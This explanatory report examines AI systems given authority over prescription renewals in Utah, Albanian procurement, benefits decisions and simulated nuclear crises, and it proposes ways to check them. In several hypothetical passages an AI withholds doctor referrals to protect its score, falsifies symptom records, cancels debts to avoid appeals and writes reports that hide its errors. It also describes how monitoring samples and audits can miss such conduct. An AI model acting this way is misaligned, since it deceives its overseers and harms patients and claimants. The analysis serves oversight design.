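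A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. The system then either proposes a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs and is not allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The agreement raises the system's authority in three phases. A doctor approves every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision after it is made. From then on, they check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

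In January, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described the pilot as working without physician involvement. In practice, it has not left the first phase. A doctor still had to approve every renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The pilot's original term ended that month, and any extension required a new state decision.

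In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, and it invited the board to judge the pilot by how often the system agreed with doctors and how often it referred patients to them (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026).

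Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months as percentages. The example below applies them to 1,000 requests.

| What the system did | Requests | What doctors thought |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed a renewal | 720 | The first doctor agreed in 655 cases and wanted more information in 65 |
| Referred the patient | 280 | The doctor agreed in 193 cases and found 87 overcautious |

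A second doctor reviewed the 65 disputed renewals and agreed with the system in about 43 of them. The company can therefore report that at least one doctor supported 97 per cent of the proposed renewals. But second opinions sought just for disagreements can only raise the agreement rate.

These percentages also omit the most important figure for safety, the share of patients needing further attention whom the system referred to a doctor. The first doctors judged that 258 patients needed further attention, and the system referred 193 of them, or 75 per cent. If the second doctors were right about the disputed cases, the share was 90 per cent.

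Both figures are rough because the sample was small and the company's own doctors did the reviewing, using information the system had gathered. Nobody was at risk of receiving an unreviewed prescription. In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also relayed Doctronic's own analyses, which rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other, and an independent evaluation had begun.

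Utah has meanwhile gone further with other companies. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that an app from Nolla Health began issuing first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels on 5 October. Doctors approve the early prescriptions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) says that for this review to be relaxed, the app's decisions must match the doctors' in at least 95 per cent of cases and it must never miss a "hard stop", a condition that makes a patient ineligible.

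### Few tests set the patient against the system's score

There is little direct evidence on whether a clinical system would act against a patient's interest to protect its score or stay in use. The staged tests of blackmail, sabotage and fraud took place in simulated companies. An outside team attacked Doctronic's system and found weaknesses, but the team was testing whether users could manipulate the system, not what the system would do to score well.

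The closest experiments test whether models will write false medical advice when told to. In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, researchers at Mass General Brigham asked five language models to write advice telling patients to switch from one drug to another for safety, although the two were the brand-name and generic versions of the same drug. The models could match the names, but OpenAI's GPT models still wrote the false advice every time. When the researchers told these models they could refuse and prompted them to recall the facts first, they refused most of the requests.

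This evidence shows models that are now old obeying a harmful user. It doesn't tell a hospital how often a system would mislead anyone on its own initiative. A hospital could test that by giving a prescription-renewal system the same simulated patients twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with a warning that it will lose its role if it refers more than 2 per cent of them to a doctor. If the system refers fewer of the patients who need a doctor when it has been warned, the warning has changed its medical decisions.

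### Four hundred patients nobody sees

A hypothetical prescription renewal service uses an AI system to handle 200,000 requests a year, and its managers judge the system by how few cases it passes to doctors. Of the patients making requests, 4,000 need a doctor. The system withholds a tenth of those referrals but decides every other case correctly, so 400 patients get a renewal when they should have had an examination.

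| Measure | No referrals withheld | A tenth withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with doctors on all cases | 100% | 99.8% |
| Agreement on the cases the system referred | 100% | 100% |
| Share of all cases referred | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Patients needing a doctor whom the system referred | 100% | 90% |

Only the last row shows how serious the problem is. Overall agreement barely changes because 98 per cent of patients did not need a doctor. A system that referred nobody would still agree with doctors 98 per cent of the time, enough to pass a 95 per cent threshold. Nolla's ban on missed hard stops is a better safeguard, although it covers only dangers that were listed in advance and that show up in the app's records.

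The fall from 4,000 to 3,600 referrals is too large to be chance, but the managers would probably welcome it, because a system that had stopped making unnecessary referrals would produce the same kind of fall. In Utah, where doctors found 31 per cent of referrals overcautious, such a reduction could be an improvement.

Random checks are less useful than they appear. A 5 per cent sample of the renewed cases would contain 9,820 patients, about 20 of whom should have seen a doctor. But if doctors query 9 per cent of sound renewals, the rate at which Utah's first reviewers queried proposed renewals, they would also query about 880 sound renewals in the sample. That number could easily vary by 50 by chance, so the 20 would not stand out.

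The service should therefore start by counting how many of the patients who need a doctor are referred by the system. It can use simulated patients with clear warning signs. Thirty simulated patients would give a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one withheld referral, if the system handles them as it does real patients. Because the system may recognise a simulation, doctors should also read a sample of the original conversations without seeing its summary or decision. The service can later use hospital records to check whether patients whose prescriptions the system renewed fell ill more often than similar patients whose prescriptions a doctor renewed.

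### How a bad target can cause this

A scoring rule can lead the system to withhold referrals even if it has no hidden aim. For example, a developer might deduct 1 point for every decision a doctor would reverse and 0.8 points for every referral, to discourage unnecessary ones.

If a patient has a probability p of needing a doctor, renewing the prescription loses p points on average and referring the patient loses 0.8 + (1 − p), so referring scores better only when p is above 0.9. A system trained on this score will renew the prescription of someone with an 85 per cent chance of needing a doctor. Without the 0.8-point penalty for referrals, it would refer anyone above 50 per cent, but that threshold is still far too high for a dangerous drug.

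The remedy is to make the score reflect the harm to patients. If the system loses 20 points for a missed referral, it refers anyone with more than a 5 per cent chance of needing a doctor. Adding the 0.8-point penalty raises that threshold only to about 9 per cent.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state writes its agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". But the first benchmark in Doctronic's agreement is the share of requests the AI approves, and one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Such tuning may be a reasonable response to overcaution, but only if somebody also measures missed referrals.

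Correcting the target also helps to identify the cause, because if referrals then return to normal, the score was probably responsible. The logs might still include a case in which a patient reported dizzy spells and the system recorded "no new symptoms" to avoid a referral. That would be deception as defined here, even if the system learned to do this from the score and had no goal beyond the current case.

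### What medical controls take on trust

Medicine has strict controls on drugs and devices, but an AI system, unlike a pill, could behave differently because it is in a trial. Each control relies on an assumption about the AI system that may be false if the system misleads people.

| Control | What it does | What it assumes about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | Compares patients' health with and without the system | It will treat later patients as it treated those in the trial |
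| Device approval | Has the FDA examine the manufacturer's evidence for a stated use | Its test results represent its behaviour in use |
| Rules on updates | Let a manufacturer agree planned changes and their tests with the FDA in advance | The tests would reveal a change in honesty as well as in accuracy |
| Monitoring after approval | Looks for faults in samples, complaints and results | The records are complete and true |
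| Malpractice liability | Lets injured patients claim compensation | Someone can discover what the system knew and did |
| Duty to report harm | Makes the company tell regulators about injuries | The harm will come to light even if the system conceals its part in it |

An AI system would find it hard to distort the results of a trial that measures strokes and hospital admissions, because it doesn't write the hospital's records. It could much more easily distort a trial that measures agreement with doctors, if the doctors see only what the system collected. Doctronic's own evidence was of the second kind. In 500 urgent-care cases, its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 per cent of the time, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81 per cent. In at least 18 per cent of cases, then, the treatment plans were counted as matching even though the diagnoses differed. The evidence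 also didn't cover prescription renewals.

Device approval has played little part in Utah's pilot. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, although the state can't waive the agency's authority over medical devices. The pilot therefore depends mainly on state supervision.

Doctronic proposes feeding clinical results back into the system's training, so the version that gets lighter review may differ from the one doctors checked. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites a similar warning from Michelle Mello of Stanford about "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the same level of scrutiny it first received.

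Mello also found it unclear who would be accountable for injuries. Doctronic's terms of service had said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. The state now forbids broad disclaimers and requires companies to carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves.

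A licensed doctor's name goes on every prescription, but under the agreement, the state will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that relied on the AI. This avoids blaming someone who made no decision, but it also gives the doctor less reason to check the renewal. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* raises the question of how a pharmacist's duty to check prescriptions applies when an AI made the decision.

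Liability and reporting depend on someone noticing the harm. Doctronic must report bad outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who has a stroke three months after a routine renewal may never connect the two, in which case neither she nor the company would report it. The state requires Nolla and another new pilot to report any severe harm within 24 hours and immediately return to full review by doctors. This is a good rule for harm that people recognise, but it would not reveal the 400 missing referrals.

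### The cost of waiting

Delays in care can also kill patients. Medical Economics (2026) gives the example of someone who runs out of blood pressure pills, waits three weeks for an appointment and skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke. Utah's memorandum cites an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, and a survey in which 22 per cent of Utah adults had no primary care provider. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care.

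The usual process for renewing prescriptions does not set a high standard for an AI system to beat. According to the memorandum, covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states may supply an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. Critics who want an AI system to have a patient's full medical record are asking for more than many human prescribers have. However, the memorandum acknowledges that those records matter most in chronic illness, which is what Doctronic's system handles.

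The figure of 125,000 deaths greatly overstates what automatic renewals could prevent. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, including its cost. Even if renewals removed all this difficulty, they would prevent 37,500 deaths a year nationally and fewer than 400 in Utah, which has about 1 per cent of the population. That would still be a very large benefit, but the pilot has not yet shown that patients take their medicines more reliably.

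If 20,000 of the illustrative service's patients would otherwise go without medicine for weeks, and 1 in 1,000 of them would suffer serious harm as a result, the system prevents serious harm to 20 patients. If 1 in 50 of the 400 patients it fails to refer suffers serious harm, it causes serious harm to 8. On these assumptions, even the faulty system is better than no system because it prevents more serious harm than it causes.

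The service can also keep the system and have a doctor approve each proposal. Patients still avoid the wait for an appointment, and the doctor may catch many of the 400. At two minutes each, reviewing 200,000 cases takes about 6,700 hours a year, roughly the work of four doctors. Those doctors could otherwise give nearly 27,000 appointments of 15 minutes. The approval step is hard to justify if hurried reviewers catch almost none of the 400.

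### What would justify more authority

Utah now lets a group of drugs qualify for the second phase after 250 filled prescriptions within that group, subject to the office's approval. This is better than counting all drugs together, but 250 is too few to reliably detect the fault in the example. About one renewal in 490 in the example is a withheld referral, so there is a 60 per cent chance that 250 filled prescriptions include none.

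The evidence should come from patients who need a doctor. If a system correctly refers 300 such patients in a row, the service can be 95 per cent confident that the system misses no more than about 1 per cent of patients who need referral. If 2 per cent of patients need a doctor, as in the example, finding 300 would take about 15,000 ordinary requests. Simulated patients could supply some of the cases sooner, provided real cases confirm the result. Doctors without a financial interest in the system should decide who needed referral, and the developer should repeat the test after any update that could affect the result.

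A randomised trial could then settle whether removing the approval step helps. Some patients would get a renewal only after a doctor approved it, and others would get one at once, with a doctor reviewing it the next day. The trial would compare missed doses, hospital admissions and deaths, and would stop if the second group did clearly worse. If the groups did equally well, doctors' time would be better spent on patients than on prior approval.

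The oversight needed could differ from drug to drug. Mistakenly renewing an allergy tablet usually does little harm, but a patient on a blood thinner who has started bleeding needs a doctor that day. Utah has removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from Doctronic's list, and the memorandum proposed that patients on blood thinners answer questions about bleeding and see a doctor regularly. A state could let the system renew allergy tablets on its own but still have a doctor approve every blood thinner renewal.

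## Government: benefits, procurement and defence

Someone whose government wrongly refuses her a benefit has nowhere else to apply, whereas she could try another bank or see a different doctor. She depends on the government to admit the mistake, and an AI system may now write the government's reports on how well it makes decisions.

### What governments have handed over

As in finance, the oldest and simplest systems have the most authority. Language models have mostly advisory roles, and several of the best-known projects are still plans.

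| Use | Nearest level of authority | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tax and benefit calculations by fixed rules | Decides, and a person reviews if the citizen objects | In use for decades |
| Flagging British benefit claims for fraud checks | Advises | In use |
| Picking out possible military targets in images, as the US Maven system does | Advises or proposes | In use |
| Drafting laws in the United Arab Emirates | Advises | Announced in 2025 |
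| Judging public tenders in Albania | None yet | Announced in 2025, planned for 2027 |
| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | None | Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will stay in control |

The last row comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which adds that language models may still shape the assessments that reach a leader. Parliaments may face a similar problem. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes a plan to give each of 83 Albanian members of parliament an AI assistant that would brief them on debates they missed and suggest responses. A member who relied on such a briefing might not notice what it left out.

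### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would oversee all public procurement. He promised that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). Diella had started that January as a chatbot that helped citizens use online government services. A week after the announcement, the government presented the avatar to parliament with a speech that described its role as helping people, not replacing them, according to Fortune (2025).

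The system had far less authority than the title of minister suggested. In March 2026 Rama said the move to AI in procurement would be completed in 2027 (NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026)). Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike* quotes him as saying that experts had written 450 pages of specifications, the World Bank had cleared them, and the government was ready to start building.

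Rama's statements that the Diella system remains to be built are better evidence than reports that it has already produced results, because he would have every reason to advertise a working system if he had one. Charter 97 (2026) cites an analysis from the German Council on Foreign Relations which found that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, but that is hard to reconcile with the government's own timetable.

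Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, and have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The suspect tenders do not include Diella's development, and prosecutors had indicted no one by August. But if the allegations are true, the people best placed to alter the system had an interest in who won tenders.

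Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, to handle particular procurement processes. He said that anyone with doubts would be able to check the process manually, "contrary to what was said at the beginning" (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). Allowing manual checks is a much better plan than relying on a supposedly incorruptible minister, provided losing bidders can see the original bids and scores as well as the system's summary.

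### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Automated decisions can do great harm even when the software is not deceptive. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the earnings benefit recipients had reported with their yearly tax records. Where the two differed, it often averaged the year's income over 26 fortnights, although entitlement depended on actual earnings in each fortnight.

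Suppose a student earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging her income over the year gives $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $13,000 while claiming and has to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement and put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. Its own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging had no proper legal basis. Tribunal members later ruled against such debts repeatedly, but the department did not appeal, so no higher court settled the question, and the rulings stayed unpublished. The Royal Commission found in 2023 that officials had also misled the ombudsman investigating the scheme.

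The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over childcare benefits, in cases going back to about 2005. It often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small paperwork mistake. From 2013 it used software to score applications for risk, and lacking Dutch nationality could raise the score. A lawyer inside the tax authority objected in 2017, and the national ombudsman published a critical report the same year. But the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

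Robodebt had more authority than the Dutch software. It raised debts with little or no human checking, while the Dutch software only chose whom officials should examine. The Dutch families suffered because officials and courts applied a harsh rule without asking whether it was fair. Keeping a system in an advisory role therefore does little good if the people it advises cannot or will not be lenient.

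A deceptive AI system could have made Robodebt last longer. The scheme calculated debts the same way whether or not people complained, so the disputed debts were representative of the rest. A system that protected its own role could have cancelled the debts of people likely to appeal, and the tribunals would have seen almost nothing wrong. The officials who withheld information from the ombudsman also left emails and memos, which the Royal Commission later read. If an AI system had written the briefings and omitted the legal problem without being told to, there might have been no such record.

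### Five thousand wrongful refusals

Suppose an AI system decides 500,000 benefit claims a year and wrongly refuses 5,000 of them, or 1 per cent. If 5 per cent of the people wrongly refused appeal, and all of them win, the agency learns of 250 mistakes. It can then report an error rate of 0.05 per cent, a twentieth of the true rate, using accurate counts of claims and successful appeals.

The visible error rate is the true error rate multiplied by the share of victims who appeal successfully. If the agency makes appealing easier or harder, the visible rate can therefore move in the opposite direction to the true rate.

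| | Wrongful refusals | Victims who appeal | Errors that come to light | Visible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5,000 | 5% | 250 | 0.05% |
| Letters that discourage appeals | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 0.01% |
| Free help with appeals | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 0.20% |
| Free help, and half as many errors | 2,500 | 20% | 500 | 0.10% |

An agency that halved its errors and helped people appeal would look twice as bad as before, while one that only changed its letters to discourage appeals would look five times better.

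Now suppose the same system also writes those letters, the yearly performance report and the case for its own renewal. If each wrongly refused person loses $6,000 a year, the agency spends $30 million less than it should. The system can list this as a saving in its report to the legislature, making the harm look like a reason for renewal.

An outsider could still find the truth in records that the system doesn't control.

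| Where to look | What it could reveal | How a misleading system could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of claims received, paid and refused | Refusals relabelled as "withdrawn" or "incomplete" | By keeping the only count of claims received |
| Tribunal rulings | Whether people who appeal usually win, and on what grounds | By conceding strong appeals before the hearing |
| Tax records | Refused applicants whose income was below the limit | It can't, unless it can edit them |
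| Repeat claims | People refused once and accepted later on the same facts | By refusing them again |
| New decisions on a random sample of refusals | The true error rate | By choosing the sample or summarising the files |

The random sample is the most informative. If officials from another body decide 300 of the refused claims again from the original documents, they should find about 30 wrongful refusals. That would imply a yearly total of roughly 3,500 to 7,000 wrongful refusals, far above the 250 in the report. The work takes 300 hours at an hour per claim. The auditors should draw the sample from the refusals, together with any claims labelled withdrawn or incomplete, because a sample of 300 from all 500,000 claims would include only about three wrongful refusals.

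Journalists and academics usually can't read benefit files because they contain private information. They can count claims and study published rulings, but checking a sample of the files requires an auditor with a legal right to see them. Without that right, the evidence may exist for years while nobody outside the agency can use it.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The public evidence on how language models would advise in a war comes mainly from simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more extreme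 one, to represent an accident.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

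King's College London, where Payne works, says tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games. This can be true even though every figure in the table is lower, because a game counts if either side used the weapons. The paper gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, so readers may need to check which of the two a headline means.

Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack just before time ran out. Payne concludes that a model which looks restrained under one time frame may be aggressive under another. But the percentages appear to be based on only six open-ended games and eight with a deadline. The games with a deadline also had different scenarios,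 so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

The models also bluffed. Claude Sonnet 4's low-level actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions went further than it had announced. This fits the definition of deception, but the rules allowed it and the target was an enemy. A government needs to know whether a model would mislead the commander it works for, and these games did not test that.

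### What the critics say

The game's design may explain much of Payne's results, since a game that rewards escalation will tend to produce it. Against other models, GPT-5.2 showed restraint in open-ended games and lost all of them, but it escalated in games with deadlines and won three-quarters of them. The study had not been peer reviewed when Live Science covered it in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

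Other simulations have gone differently. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players avoided war at first, which surprised League and Dawson enough that they raised the stakes. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that nuclear use in such simulations usually stays limited and rarely leads to all-out nuclear war. Payne's games partly support this, since a player deliberately chose all-out war in only one of them, but even limited nuclear use would be a catastrophe.

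Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. The share of answers that recommended either threatening to use them or using them ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model.

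Game length explains part of the gap between under 2 per cent and Payne's 64 to 86 per cent. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 27 per cent of games that long. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the models, the scenarios and the pressure of an opponent who keeps escalating.

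The benchmark's most useful result for a defence ministry is how often the models changed their answers. Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of responses for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

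Models that answer consistently are not necessarily restrained either. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often. The study has no human answers for comparison, and its fixed options left out steps such as private talks. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options on a sample of arms-control questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 responses and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

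When a model's answers vary between runs, a dishonest adviser can also keep asking until he gets the one he wants. If the model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of runs, an adviser who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. He can then show his superior a genuine printout of that run and leave out the others. A ministry should therefore keep every run in a log that the adviser can't edit, and show decision-makers how often the answers differed.

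### Why mistakes in defence are harder to correct

Secrecy keeps many people from noticing mistakes. A family refused a benefit knows the money hasn't come and can complain. The people harmed by a mistaken strike may be dead or in enemy territory, and the force that carried it out usually holds most of the evidence. Outside researchers can't count the force's errors, and rival suppliers can't compare results.

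Officers check target reports less reliably when they have less time. Suppose they catch 90 per cent of false reports when they have half an hour for each, but 40 per cent when they have three minutes. With the shorter time, six times as many false reports lead to action. The armed forces may have good military reasons to act in three minutes, and they will have more if an enemy uses AI to move faster.

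Some military actions also cannot be undone. A bank can cap its losses and a benefits agency can pay arrears, but a missile strike cannot be reversed. An opponent may retaliate before either side learns that the report that prompted the strike was wrong, which could escalate the conflict.

Under these conditions, the AI system should have less authority, and the people using it need evidence from outside it. A commander should be able to confirm a target from at least one source that the system neither selected nor summarised. Evaluators who have security clearance and don't report to that commander should test the system under realistic time pressure, planting false reports to measure how many of them officers catch. A legislative committee with security clearance should see the results, since the public can't. A faster recommendation from the system doesn't replace independent confirmation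 of an irreversible act, even when there is no time to get that confirmation.

### What a state needs beyond a firm's controls

Caps, planted errors and a tested fallback are as useful to a government as to a bank. But a government can also use the law to take people's money or liberty, so it has some duties to them that a firm may not have.

First, it has to give people reasons they can check. The Australian student could have seen the mistake at once from a letter showing the $1,000 that the scheme had assumed she earned each fortnight, but not from one that said only "Your income was too high." The letter should give the recorded facts and rule behind the decision, not an explanation that the AI system writes afterwards.

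She also needs an appeal to a person who can decide the case again from the original documents, and the agency should not collect a disputed debt until that person has decided. EU data protection law generally bars fully automated decisions with serious effects, though national laws can make exceptions. Since few victims appeal, a better safeguard is to let the system approve claims but only propose refusals, as California requires of health insurers. If an official spends 20 minutes on each of the 50,000 refusals in the example, the agency needs about ten full-time staff. It would still have to plant errors to test whether those staff catch them.

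A legislature should decide whether a system may have such authority, and for how long. Robodebt's lawyers had said that income averaging would need a change in the law, and a debate in parliament might have exposed the flaw before the first debt letter went out. If approval expired after two years, the agency would have to return with new evidence. That evidence should come from a body whose budget and staff don't depend on the agency. Otherwise the legislature, like the bank's committee, will rely on the system's own advice when deciding whether to renew it.

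Public registers, such as those in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, help outsiders learn that a system exists. But an entry is of little use if it gives only a name and a purpose. It should also state the system's level of authority, the number of decisions and refusals each year, the error rate from a random sample, who evaluated the system and when its approval expires. Laws that require audits of AI developers don't provide this information, because they cover the model and not how an agency uses it.

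### Could AI reduce corruption or bias?

Rama's basic argument for Diella deserves consideration. Software doesn't need money, has no relatives to favour and can treat every bid alike. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that standard procedures could limit patronage and officials' discretion, although Albania did not plan to leave procurement to Diella alone.

Auditors can also test an AI system in a way that nobody can test an official, by entering the same bid a hundred times with only the company name changed and checking whether the score changes. The same test, with only the nationality changed on a childcare application, could have exposed the unfair factor in the Dutch risk scores. Auditors should mix the test cases with ordinary work so that the system is less likely to detect them.

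But software can shift corruption from the officials who judge tenders to the people who control the system or write the tenders. If one system judges tenders for ten agencies, a briber no longer has to reach an official in each agency. He needs only the person who can change how the system weighs price against experience. Alfapress, summarising the *New York Times*, reports a related worry that someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption or feed it inaccurate data. Even software that works as intended can give a rigged result if an official writes the tender so that only one firm qualifies.

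The benefit therefore depends on who can alter the criteria, whether every change is recorded, whether outsiders can check the results, and how success is measured. Rama has cited a higher ratio of winning companies to tenders as a sign of wider access. Albania held 5,766 procurement procedures in 2025, down from 6,811 in 2024, according to the European Commission figures in Tv Klan's *Nga privilegjet e investitorëve strategjikë te pastrimi i parave*. That drop alone would have raised the ratio by 18 per cent, even if the number of winners had stayed the same.

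The same report gives better baseline figures. In 2025 about 23.5 per cent of Albanian tenders went to the only bidder, and the authorities cancelled 38 per cent. If the new system works, the share of tenders won by a sole bidder should fall without a rise in cancellations, and firms that had stopped bidding should return. An auditor could ask those firms whether they have returned, without relying on the system or the agency that runs it.
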